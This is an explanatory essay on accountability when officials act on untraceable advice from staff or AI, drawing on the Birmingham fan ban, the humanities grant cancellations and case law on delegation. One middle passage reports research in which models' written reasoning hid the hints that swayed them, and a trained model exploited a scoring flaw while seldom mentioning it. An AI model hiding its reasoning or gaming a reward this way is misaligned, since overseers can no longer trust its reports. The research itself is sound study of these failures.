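# Accountability for decisions based on human and automated advice that cannot be traced

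## What happens when a decision rests on advice that cannot be traced?

In April 2025, US officials cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants under the name of an agency head who had not made the decision, federal judge McMahon found in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 28 February 2026, an air strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, reportedly killed more than 120 children. Lotz reported in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026) that a United Nations mission had concluded the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

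After both cases, people asked what part advice, including advice from software, had played in an official act. The question arises because public officials seldom work alone. A minister, a licensing chief or a field commander reads what staff have written, hears from a lawyer, looks at a program's output, and signs. If the staff, the lawyer and the program all recommended the same thing, nobody may be able to establish later which recommendation influenced the decision. An adviser's influence is untraceable when the records do not show it, no test can reproduce it, and the people involved cannot testify to it.

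Being unable to trace advice usually does no damage, because most decisions turn out tolerably and nobody reviews them. It matters when a decision goes wrong and a court, a parliament or an injured person wants to know why.

### Deciding, advising and delegating

The decision-maker is the person or body with the legal power to decide, who signs the letter or gives the order. An adviser recommends but has no legal power to decide. An adviser can be a person or an advisory system, which is software that ranks, scores, summarises or recommends for a human decision-maker. Armed forces call these decision-support systems. A decision-maker who asks for advice keeps the power to decide, whereas delegation passes a legal power to someone else to exercise.

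The statute behind the US National Endowment for the Humanities, the agency in the grants case, contains all of these roles, which McMahon describes in detail. Congress gave the agency's Chairperson the power to award grants "with the advice of the National Council on the Humanities", which reviews applications and makes recommendations. The Council consists of the Chairperson and 26 private citizens whom the President appoints. The Chairperson must wait for the Council's recommendation before approving or refusing an application, unless the Council takes unreasonably long, but does not have to follow it. McMahon contrasts this with the sister statute for the arts. Under that statute, the chair may not approve an application that the council has turned down, so the council is more than an adviser.

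The same statute allows the Council to delegate its authority to the Chairperson for applications of $30,000 or less, and the Chairperson can then act without waiting for a recommendation. The Council must review each such action afterwards, and the total may not exceed a tenth of the year's appropriation. It is unusual for a council to delegate upwards to the head of the agency, but the arrangement still differs from advice because it needs a legal basis and written terms and has a financial limit.

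How often a decision-maker agrees with an adviser is a poor guide to which of these relations holds. Adam Wolfson, the agency's acting chair at the time of the lawsuit, testified that chairs had accepted the Council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time because they trusted the peer review behind them. McMahon treated that history as an example of the statute working normally, since the chairs had heard the advice, mostly taken it, and still made the decisions themselves.

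The same scheme applies to software, though less neatly. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) describe how governments decide to go to war. Civilian leaders usually make the decision, after a process that involves military staff, intelligence analysts and legal advisers. AI can enter that process at any level. It may pick out enemy vehicles in an image, as a junior analyst would, or set out likely scenarios and recommend courses of action, as a senior analyst would. Müller and colleagues distinguish systems intended to replace a human decision-maker from systems intended to assist one, and only the second kind are advisers. But assistance can strongly influence a decision. Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, argues that military decision-support systems will inevitably shape decisions through how they process data, present information and propose options, even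 where their only purpose is to help.

So legal power and actual influence are separate. Before a decision is made, anyone can look up who has the power to make it. How much an adviser influenced it is a question of fact that someone has to investigate afterwards, and the investigation may fail.

### What accountability consists of

Used loosely, "accountability" is simply praise for officials who behave openly and well. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which others can hold an actor to account. The mechanism is what matters when a decision has already gone wrong.

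Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an individual or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

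Two choices in this definition matter for untraceable advice. Scholars have disagreed over whether accountability requires only reporting and debate or also the possibility of a sanction. Bovens takes the second view, because the possibility of a sanction separates being called to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences", however, because an ombudsman often has no power to punish anybody but can still get a wrong put right. He also argues that transparency is not enough. Publishing the file gives a forum information to work with, but it does not oblige any particular person to read it or answer for it.

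When a decision rests on advice, it helps to split accountability into three parts: giving an account, having the act attributed to you, and bearing a consequence. Bovens's definition states the first and last explicitly. It implies attribution in the words "his or her conduct", since nobody can justify conduct until it is settled whose conduct it was. The introductory chapter *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who explicitly includes attribution. He says accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as well as applying standards and sanctions.

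The parts of accountability can be separated. A minister may resign over the error of an official she has never met, and so bear the consequence of something she did not do. An official may give a full and honest account and face no consequences. The separation is greater with an advisory system. A language model can generate text that has the form of a reason, but no forum can oblige it to appear, and a fine or dismissal would not be a consequence for it. It can influence an act without being an actor in Bovens's sense. Accountability for its share in a decision therefore has to fall to some person or organisation, or to nobody.

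### The clinic

In a hypothetical case, the head of a health regulator has the legal power to suspend a clinic's licence if its patients are in danger. She receives recommendations to suspend one clinic from an inspector who has visited it, the regulator's lawyer, and a language model that the regulator uses as an advisory system. She signs the suspension. The clinic closes, its patients lose their treatment, and some of them come to harm. It then emerges that the suspension was a mistake because the clinic's patients had not been in danger.

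It now emerges that the inspector had drafted the report with the same model. Nobody saved the session, so there is no record of what the inspector typed or what the model returned, and the finished report doesn't show which sentences came from which. The developer has since retired that version of the model, so nobody can run the inspector's notes through it again. The inspector remembers the visit and using the model, but cannot say whether the judgement that patients were in danger came before the draft or along with it. The head had three recommendations, and nobody can now tell how many separate judgements they were based on.

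Every person involved in the clinic case can still be named, the head clearly had the power she used, and everyone accepts that the outcome was wrong. That agreement about the outcome makes the case easier than many real ones. Müller and colleagues point out that nobody reviewing a decision to start a war can know what would have happened otherwise, so it is almost impossible to show that the advice was bad. In the clinic case, the only doubt is how the error reached the head.

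### Four questions about one signature

"Who was responsible?" is at least four questions, though people who are angry about the clinic will tend to ask it as if it were one.

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was made lawfully, not whether it was the best one. The court asks whether the head of the regulator had the power to make the decision, followed the procedure and considered what she had to consider. The mistake about the danger does not settle whether the decision was lawful. A regulator can act lawfully on evidence that later turns out to be false. It can also act unlawfully in closing a clinic that really was dangerous, for instance if the wrong official made the decision.

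On these facts, the head made the decision, because she had the power to make it, read the file and could have refused. None of that depends on knowing how much the model contributed. Her signature is good evidence that she made the decision but does not prove it by itself, as the name at the foot of the grant letters shows.

If whoever signs a decision must answer for everything, a forum always has somebody to question, but that person may not be able to explain the advice behind the decision. The head can truthfully say that three advisers agreed, but she can only refer the forum to them if it asks why. Bovens counts prevention among the purposes of accountability, and dismissing her would not tell the regulator whether to retrain its inspectors or stop using the model.

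The loss of the session matters most when assigning blame, because blame depends on what each person knew, could have done and ought to have done. The inspector may have carelessly let the program's wording turn a mild concern into a grave one, or may have misjudged the clinic and used the program only to tidy the prose. No surviving evidence shows which happened. The lawyer may have been entitled to rely on the inspector's findings, or may have had reason to doubt them. Others who may be to blame do not appear in the file. Müller and colleagues draw attention to "integrators", who stand between the developers of an AI system and its users and fit it into an organisation's existing procedures. Somebody at the regulator introduced the model without arranging for sessions to be saved, and that person may be more to blame than anyone who advised on the clinic. There may also be nobody who meets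 the usual conditions for blame, a situation that philosophers call a responsibility gap.

The patients have suffered their loss whether or not anybody was at fault. Depending on the country and the kind of claim, the law may require the regulator, as an organisation, to compensate them even if no individual inside it is found to be at fault, or it may require proof of fault and leave the patients with nothing if that proof is missing.

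Human rights organisations keep some of these questions apart. After the Minab school strike, Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* called for an inquiry into how the targeting decisions were made, including any use of AI. It also called for suspects to be prosecuted "where sufficient evidence exists" and for victims to receive full reparation. Amnesty applied the evidence condition only to prosecution and did not make the families' compensation wait until a guilty individual was identified.

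Almost any combination of answers is possible for the clinic. A court might find that the suspension was lawful and that the head made it, while a disciplinary panel blames the inspector and the regulator pays the patients. Or the court might quash the suspension because of a procedural fault for which no one deserves much blame.

### Why the law looks for persons

Two bodies of law deal with most decisions of this kind. Administrative law is meant to keep public officials within the powers given to them by the legislature and the constitution, and to let the people affected challenge officials who exceed those powers. MTSU's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* quotes McMahon on the public's strong interest in officials acting "within the bounds set by Congress and the Constitution". The law of war is meant to limit the suffering that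 armed conflict causes, especially among civilians. In a statement on the Iran conflict, the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organisation of judges and lawyers, named the central principles of this law: distinction, which confines attacks to military targets; precaution, which requires practicable steps to spare civilians; and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain.

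Accountability in both administrative law and war depends on a chain of identifiable people. In administrative law, the chain makes the power legitimate. Voters elect a Congress and a President, the President appoints the Chairperson of the humanities agency with the Senate's consent, and the Chairperson decides on grants after hearing the Council. If someone outside that chain makes the decision, voters lose control of it. In war, orders pass down a chain of command and information passes up it. States answer for what their forces do, but criminal liability falls on individuals, and a prosecutor has to show what a particular person knew and did. This difference was visible within weeks of the Minab strike, when the Geneva Centre's *Urgent Debate on the Protection of Children and Education Institutions* (2026) placed the duty to investigate on the State that had carried out the attack, but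 added that "questions remain about who in the chain of command is liable".

The clinic's chain of accountability stops at the draft, although it looks complete on paper. The head can explain that she relied on the inspector, and the inspector can explain that the report was based on a visit and a draft, but nobody is left to answer questions about the draft.

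## Why can an adviser's influence be impossible to trace?

In the clinic case, an investigator cannot trace what influenced the inspector's draft because nobody saved the session, the developer has retired the model, and the inspector cannot separate memories of the visit from memories of the draft. Even if all of that could be recovered, it would still be hard to isolate one adviser's influence, because three advisers recommended the same thing and the head might have suspended the licence without any one of them.

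Some of the difficulty in tracing an adviser's influence is avoidable. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 papers and 27 expert interviews to distinguish obstacles to accountability that better standards or audits could remove from conditions that prevent it however hard people try. The regulator could easily have saved the session, but an inspector's inability to tell where a judgement came from is much harder to fix.

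### Records that nobody kept

An inspector who wants a colleague's opinion usually asks by email or in person, and an investigator can question the colleague later. A session with a language model leaves a record only if the software stores it and nobody deletes it. The inspector then puts the model's text into a draft, later drafts overwrite earlier ones, and the finished report carries only the inspector's name. If the regulator never approved the model, the inspector also has a reason to keep quiet about using it. The lawyer and the head then read the report as one person's account of a visit.

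Aston Villa were to play the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, and West Midlands Police recommended keeping the visiting fans out. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, responsibility for the decision ultimately lay with Birmingham City Council, which issues the ground's safety certificate. A safety advisory group advised the council, and the police advised the group. On 16 October the group advised against admitting any Maccabi fans. After heavy public criticism it met again on 24 October, when it had a written police report. That report listed Maccabi's most recent match in the UK as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, which never took place.

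On 1 December, Members of Parliament asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the match. He attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. At a second hearing on 6 January, transcribed in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said "We do not use AI" and blamed one officer's Google search. When the chair asked whether he meant Google's AI function, he replied that, from what his staff had told him, it was just a Google search. The assistant chief constable beside him also denied any use of AI.

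Another interviewee from the force gave inspectors a different account, Cooke (2026) reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary. The interviewee said clearly that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

Guildford (2026) then wrote to the MPs on 15 January and reconstructed the route. The force's intelligence manager had run the Copilot search on 5 September to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The manager emailed the result that day to the silver commander (the officer who plans an operation's tactics), who put it in the plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented it at the first planning meeting at gold level, where commanders set the strategy, and five weeks later it reached the document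 for the advisory group. A football officer had separately searched Google for the same fact, which may be why the people who made the denials thought them well founded.

Guildford did not learn about the Copilot search until 9 January, four months after it took place. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him before the second hearing. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first tell him or the assistant chief constable about it. Other people in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee thought he should have found out too, since he had faced the question five weeks earlier.

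The origin of one sentence became clear only after two hearings and an inspection with about 200 documents and 20 interviews, even though that sentence was easy to trace because anyone can check whether a football match took place. If Copilot had described a real match but made the visiting fans sound somewhat worse than they were, nobody would have had much reason to ask where the paragraph came from.

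The file contained material of that less conspicuous kind. Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 had led to serious disorder, and the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about it also came from a Copilot query. On 10 October, six days before the group settled on the ban, the gold commander at the time wrote to its chair and made questionable statements about Amsterdam, including that "people were thrown into the river". The committee attributed some of these statements to an AI search but did not say which. The Dutch police told Cooke about one person who had gone into a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

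The human advice was no better documented. On 1 October a West Midlands officer held a video call with the Dutch commanders who had policed the Ajax match. Nobody recorded it. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email eight days later and disposed of the originals. Cooke interviewed people on both ends of the call and still could not establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had told the officer.

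The police report said 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty in Amsterdam, but the force's own records of the Dutch briefing gave about 2,000. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israeli national team's match in Paris. The chief constable told MPs that 5,000 was a "professional assumption" about what several days of policing would require. The figure could have come from a misheard remark or a planner's estimate, and the notes that could have shown which are missing.

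The conduct investigation may establish more. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and was investigating five people. One is a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The allegations may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The force has meanwhile barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). Such a ban may reduce the use of AI, but it also gives anyone who still uses it a stronger motive not to disclose it.

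### Models that nobody can run again

Suppose the clinic's regulator had kept the inspector's notes and lost only the record of the session with the model. The obvious remedy would be to run the notes through the model again.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) explains that a language model's output depends on its weights (the numbers that training produces), the text in the prompt, and a sampling procedure that picks each next word from a range of probable ones. The model retains nothing between sessions unless somebody adds a log or a database around it. The article is conceptual and has no experiments, but this description of the technology is standard. An investigator who wants to recreate the inspector's draft therefore needs the same weights, the same prompt and the same random choices during sampling.

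Once a developer retires a model, outsiders can no longer use its weights. The developer does not have to destroy them, though, and in November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A court could therefore ask for them. But the weights are only part of what the inspector used. Developers also give their models standing instructions that users do not see, and may change these without notice. A search assistant may add live web results to the prompt, so the same question could produce a different prompt in January than it did in September, even if the model has not changed.

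A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when a user with enough access has switched sampling off, so that the model always picks the most probable next word. In September 2025 Horace He, an engineer at Thinking Machines Lab, sent one open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with sampling off and got 80 different answers. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens, the word fragments in which models write, and then most gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and a few as "New York City". The answers varied because the server processes requests from many users in batches. The size of the batch changes the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks. After the software was rewritten so that batch size had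 no effect, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Someone who controls the server and planned for it beforehand can repeat a run exactly. The clinic's regulator didn't control the server and hadn't planned ahead. If it got the weights, the most it could do would be to run the notes through the model a hundred times. Perhaps sixty drafts would contain "in danger" and forty "cause for concern". Such counts can support a statistical estimate of the model's influence in general, but they can't show which phrase the inspector saw that afternoon.

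Even if the session had survived, along with the model's explanation of its answer, that explanation might not show what produced the answer. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning is a record of what produced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer or hidden data that seemed to contain the solution. They then took the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

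Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in only 39 percent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Both models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. The researchers also trained a model in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

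Both models date from early 2025 and developers have long since replaced them, so the percentages may not hold for whatever a regulator uses today. Exam questions with planted hints also differ from an inspection report. But a model's reasoning is still better evidence that a remark influenced its advice than that it didn't. If the reasoning mentions the inspector's opening remark that the clinic "ought to close", that is some reason to think the remark counted, but it may have counted just as much if the reasoning covers only hygiene records. The investigator learns more from the inspector's side of the transcript, where the remark would appear, than from the model's explanation.

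### People who do not know what moved them

With the files gone and the model out of reach, the investigator can still question the inspector, who is honest and wants to help. But psychologists have long doubted that people can reliably report what influenced their choices. In a well-known 1977 demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the rightmost pair by almost four to one. When the researchers asked for reasons, no shopper spontaneously mentioned the pair's position.

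A language model's influence on people who write with it can be hard to trace because they may not notice it. In 2023 Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, and the others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favoring one side. Independent judges found that the posts written with the assistant leaned toward the side it favored. A survey afterwards found that those writers' own opinions had shifted in the same direction, and that most of them had not noticed any influence.

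Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two more experiments of this type, in which 2,582 people in total wrote about contested public questions. Again, opinions moved towards the assistant's position and most participants were unaware of it. Warning people about the bias, either before or after the task, did not reduce the effect. This goes beyond automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, because people who do not know that an opinion came from outside have no reason to check it.

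It is uncertain how far this applies to professionals. The participants wrote briefly about subjects in which they had little at stake, and they were surveyed immediately afterwards. An inspector who has walked through a clinic has first-hand observations that suggested text cannot replace. The suggestions probably have less effect on the inspector's view of what was there than on their view of how serious it was, but the outcome in this case depended on how serious they thought it was.

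Such experiments also cannot show whether an assistant influenced any one person. The researchers could detect the influence because they had assigned people to assistants at random and could compare the groups, but nobody knows what a given participant would have written otherwise. The inspector wrote only one report about one clinic, so there is no comparison group.

Memory adds a separate problem, because an inspector may have known at the time which sentences came from the model but since forgotten. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people come up with ideas and develop them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants tried to recall which ideas and texts they had produced with AI. They were less accurate where they had used it, and least accurate where the work was mixed, for instance where the idea was their own and the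 chatbot had helped develop it. An inspector who has a model turn their notes from a visit into findings is doing similarly mixed work, and an inquiry will seldom question the inspector within a week.

A declaration of AI use at the end of a report depends on the author's memory, unless the author fills it in while writing. Sworn testimony also depends on memory. An inspector who says "that was my own judgement" may be sincere but mistaken, and a cross-examiner has nothing to test the answer against.

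### When every adviser agrees

Now suppose that the session, the drafts and a reliable memory of both have all survived. The head had recommendations to suspend from the inspector, the lawyer and the model, and the investigator wants to know which of them caused the suspension.

Courts commonly use the "but for" test of causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act. Suppose an inspector, a lawyer and a model each recommend suspending a licence, and the head of the agency would suspend it on any two recommendations. If any one of the three were removed, she would still suspend the licence because the other two would remain. Under the test, none of the recommendations caused the suspension, although she would not have ordered it without them.

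Lawyers faced this problem long before software, in cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a solution in *Causation in Tort Law* in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, a condition is a cause if it belonged to a group of conditions, all actually present, that was enough to bring about the result but would not have been enough without it. In the clinic, the inspector's and the lawyer's recommendations were enough together, but the lawyer's alone would not have been, so the inspector's recommendation is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two recommendations.

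The answer depends on what the head would have required, and the same three signatures on the file fit several different rules.

| What the head would have required | Causes under "but for" | Causes under NESS |
|---|---|---|
| Any one recommendation | None | All three |
| Any two recommendations | None | All three |
| All three recommendations | All three | All three |
| The inspector's, whatever the others advised | The inspector's | The inspector's |
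| The inspector's and at least one other | The inspector's | All three |

The NESS test can be used to identify causes that the "but for" test misses, but applying it requires facts that are hard to get. An investigator has to know the head's rule for how many advisers are enough, and the head may never have had one. People who sign dozens of decisions a month do not usually set such a rule beforehand, and the head's answer afterwards is open to the same doubts as the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings.

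Whether advice contributed to a decision also depends on the order of events. In a standard example, a man drinks poison and somebody shoots him dead before it takes effect. The shot killed him, not the poison, because he died before the poison could kill him. Similarly, if the head made her decision when she read the inspector's report and never opened the model's output, that output contributed nothing by itself, however firmly it recommended suspension. A file that holds all three documents does not show which of them she had read when she decided.

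Even with all the facts, the NESS test shows only whether each adviser contributed to the decision. It cannot rank the three advisers, though a disciplinary panel would probably want a ranking.

The police witnesses in Birmingham faced these questions, though they didn't use the same terms. At the January hearing the chief constable agreed that the information from the Dutch police had been the "tipping point". The assistant chief constable, asked for the "clincher", would not say there was one. He later described hostility in the local community and the Dutch account of the fans, and told the Home Affairs Committee that "those two things together posed a sufficient risk". This is close to a NESS claim, in which the two conditions were jointly sufficient. He had taken command only on 17 October, the day after the group settled on the ban, so he was also reconstructing other people's reasoning.

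The invented match, mentioned in a line about when Maccabi had last visited, does not appear in his account and probably does not belong in any sufficient set. The IOPC says the document containing it "underpinned the decision", but that can be true only of the group's second review on 24 October, when the ban was already eight days old. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the exaggerated claims about Amsterdam in their oral briefing on 16 October, but he thought the commanders would have had them in mind when choosing what to recommend. Nobody has shown whether the commanders would have recommended a ban without those claims.

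### What agreement is worth

When three advisers agree, it is hard to tell which of them caused the decision. The decision also looks safer than it would with one adviser, but how much safer it is depends on whether they reached their views separately.

Suppose the head starts with even odds that the clinic is dangerous, and that each adviser is right 80 percent of the time, whether a clinic is dangerous or safe. An adviser is then four times as likely to report danger at a dangerous clinic (80 percent) as at a safe one (20 percent). One report of danger moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 percent. If a second adviser independently reports danger, the odds rise to 16:1, or 94 percent. A third independent report brings them to 64:1, or 98.5 percent. If the second and third advisers copied the first, they would have given the same report whether the clinic was dangerous or safe,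 so their reports add no information and the probability stays at 80 percent.

The gap is wider when the clinic is safe. Three independent advisers will all condemn it one time in 125, whereas three who share one judgement will do so one time in five.

Real advisers often fall somewhere between independence and copying. If there is an even chance, separately for the lawyer and the model, that each simply followed the inspector, the three reports justify odds of 9:1, or 90 percent, that the clinic is dangerous. That figure assumes even odds before the reports came in, which is too high if most clinics that come to the regulator's attention are safe. If only one in twenty is dangerous, three independent reports bring the probability to 77 percent, and three copies of one report bring it to 17 percent. A suspension is arguable at 77 percent, but at 17 percent the head would be closing a clinic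 that is probably safe, even though all three reports agree.

She cannot tell these situations apart by reading the recommendations. The inspector drafted the report with the same model that later advised her, and the lawyer took the facts from the report. If the word "danger" entered through the draft, the model was the common source of all three recommendations, although the advisers seemed separate. Causation would then be easier to state, because none of the three recommendations would have been made without the draft. The draft would pass the "but for" test that each recommendation fails. But somebody would first have to show that the word came from the draft, and the session that could show this is gone.

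A regulator may not avoid the problem by buying its second opinion from a different developer, because models from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors when their developers and architectures were different.

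Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in the same year, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. After correcting for the agreement expected between two models that are both often right, they found that mistakes were growing more similar as models became more capable. They also found that a model used as a judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, which is a problem for anyone who uses one system to check another. These are benchmark results on models that newer ones have overtaken, and they give no figure for clinic inspections, but they are evidence against treating a different brand name as proof of a separate judgement.

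Human advisers have made the same mistake without software. In 2000 and 2001, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany told German intelligence officers that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his story to the United States but largely kept American officers from questioning him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost a hundred reports of his claims under the codename Curveball, and American analysts relied on these reports in the national intelligence estimate of October 2002. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell cited four human sources for the laboratories before the United Nations Security Council. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the next month.

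A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that virtually all the intelligence on the mobile laboratories had come from Curveball, and that he had made it up. The apparent corroboration was unreliable because another of the four sources was also a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had identified him as one in May 2002, but the warning did not reach the people who kept using his reports. In 2011 Curveball publicly admitted that he had lied.

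An analyst who saw a hundred reports, a formal estimate and four sources had reason to feel sure, but nearly all of the information came from one man whom almost no American had met. The commission could trace it to him because the agencies had filed his reports under a single codename. Once the inspector has pasted a language model's paragraph into a report, the paragraph has no such label.

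## When does following a recommendation mean that someone else decided?

The head of the clinic's regulator agreed with three advisers, and nobody can establish which of them she followed. A lawyer for the clinic could challenge the suspension without establishing this, by arguing that she followed her advisers so completely that she never decided anything, and that somebody else therefore used the power the legislature had given her. If a court agreed, the suspension would be unlawful.

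Courts developed their rules on this for clerks, colleagues and political superiors, and they are now applying them to software.

### Powers that an official must use in person

An official given a power by statute must exercise it personally unless the statute allows someone else to. Lawyers call this the rule that a delegate may not delegate, because the official already holds the power as the legislature's delegate. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec judge Sheehan (2026) quoted the Supreme Court of Canada's version of the rule, under which the statute can give this permission expressly or by implication.

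Torkin Manes' *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, a law firm's commentary on Canadian law, explains that the rule against delegation covers only decisions involving real discretion or judgement, so an official may hand purely administrative tasks to others. Even where a statute lets an official pass discretion on, a Canadian court will check that standards exist to guide the recipient. A regulator could therefore let a program sort licence files by date, but letting it choose which clinics to close would need a basis in statute and, in Canada, criteria that limit the choice.

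If the rule were applied strictly, a modern government could not function, because a minister holds far more powers than one person can use. The English Court of Appeal addressed this problem in 1943 in Carltona v Commissioners of Works. The government had requisitioned a food factory during the war, and the owners objected that a civil servant had signed the order without the minister considering it. Lord Greene held that the official's decision was, in law, the minister's own. On this view, no delegation takes place, because the minister still answers to Parliament for what officials do, including for giving an important matter to someone too junior.

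Some powers are too serious for this exception. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the former Sinn Féin leader, for trying to escape from detention without trial in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order detaining him, but the court held that the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider it personally.

Lord Greene's reasoning does not fit a computer program well, because it depends on officials whom a minister can select and call to account. The UK Parliament passed legislation where it wanted computers to decide. Under the Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation.

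### Taking orders and refusing to listen

Officials can also formally hold a power but give it up in practice, for example by acting under dictation, which means obeying someone who has no legal power over the decision. In 1946 the manager of Quebec's liquor commission cancelled the licence of Frank Roncarelli, a Montreal restaurant owner who had been posting bail for Jehovah's Witnesses. The manager had first consulted the Premier, Maurice Duplessis, who told him to go ahead. Roncarelli sued Duplessis, who argued among other things that the manager had made up his own mind. In 1959 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Premier's intervention had caused the cancellation, and it ordered Duplessis to pay damages.

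An official can surrender a decision to someone else without receiving an order. In the English case of Lavender v Minister of Housing (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister refused permission because his policy was to release such land only if the agriculture minister did not object. The court quashed the refusal. The housing minister could consult his colleague and give his view great weight, but he had in effect let him decide, as the policy set out in his decision letter showed. A regulator would be in much the same position if it had a written policy of suspending any clinic its software flagged unless the software withdrew the flag.

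The related ban on fettering discretion prohibits officials from binding themselves to a fixed rule. In British Oxygen v Board of Trade (1970), the Board refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and the company had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, holding that an authority with many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it will still listen to anyone with something new to say. A score threshold can likewise be lawful if an official is willing to hear why a particular score is wrong and can depart from it.

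In the United States, the best-known statement of the problem comes from a dispute over livestock fees. The Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that market agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The agents complained that he had not heard or read the evidence or considered their arguments. An acting secretary had listened to the oral argument, but the Secretary signed the order. In Morgan v. United States (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear." The Court held that, if the complaint was true, the agents had not received the hearing that the statute required.

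He used "hear" in a looser sense than sitting in the room. An examiner may take the evidence and subordinates may sift and analyse it, as long as the person who decides then considers it. When the case returned to the lower court, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the bulky record to get its drift and had read the agents' briefs. The Supreme Court struck the order down in 1938 for another reason and saw no need to discuss how thoroughly he had read. Later rulings made it harder to question officials about how they had considered the evidence.

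An official can consult widely, read a summary instead of the whole file, and agree with every adviser, and still be the one who decides.

### Who cancelled the humanities grants?

The letters that cancelled the humanities grants in April 2025 carried the name of Michael McDonald, then acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities. The people who wrote and sent them worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit President Trump had created within his executive office. McMahon reconstructed this from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

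Early in 2025, the agency's staff reviewed grants awarded under President Biden. They rated each grant's connection to subjects that new executive orders had targeted, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as high, medium, low or "not applicable". Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March and received the staff spreadsheet the next day. Neither had worked in government before joining the administration or had experience judging humanities projects. They read the short project descriptions in the spreadsheet but none of the applications.

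Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He put each description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required an answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with yes or no and included a brief explanation. He did not define DEI for the model and did not know how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes, and for a whaling museum that had described its planned exhibition as "inclusive".

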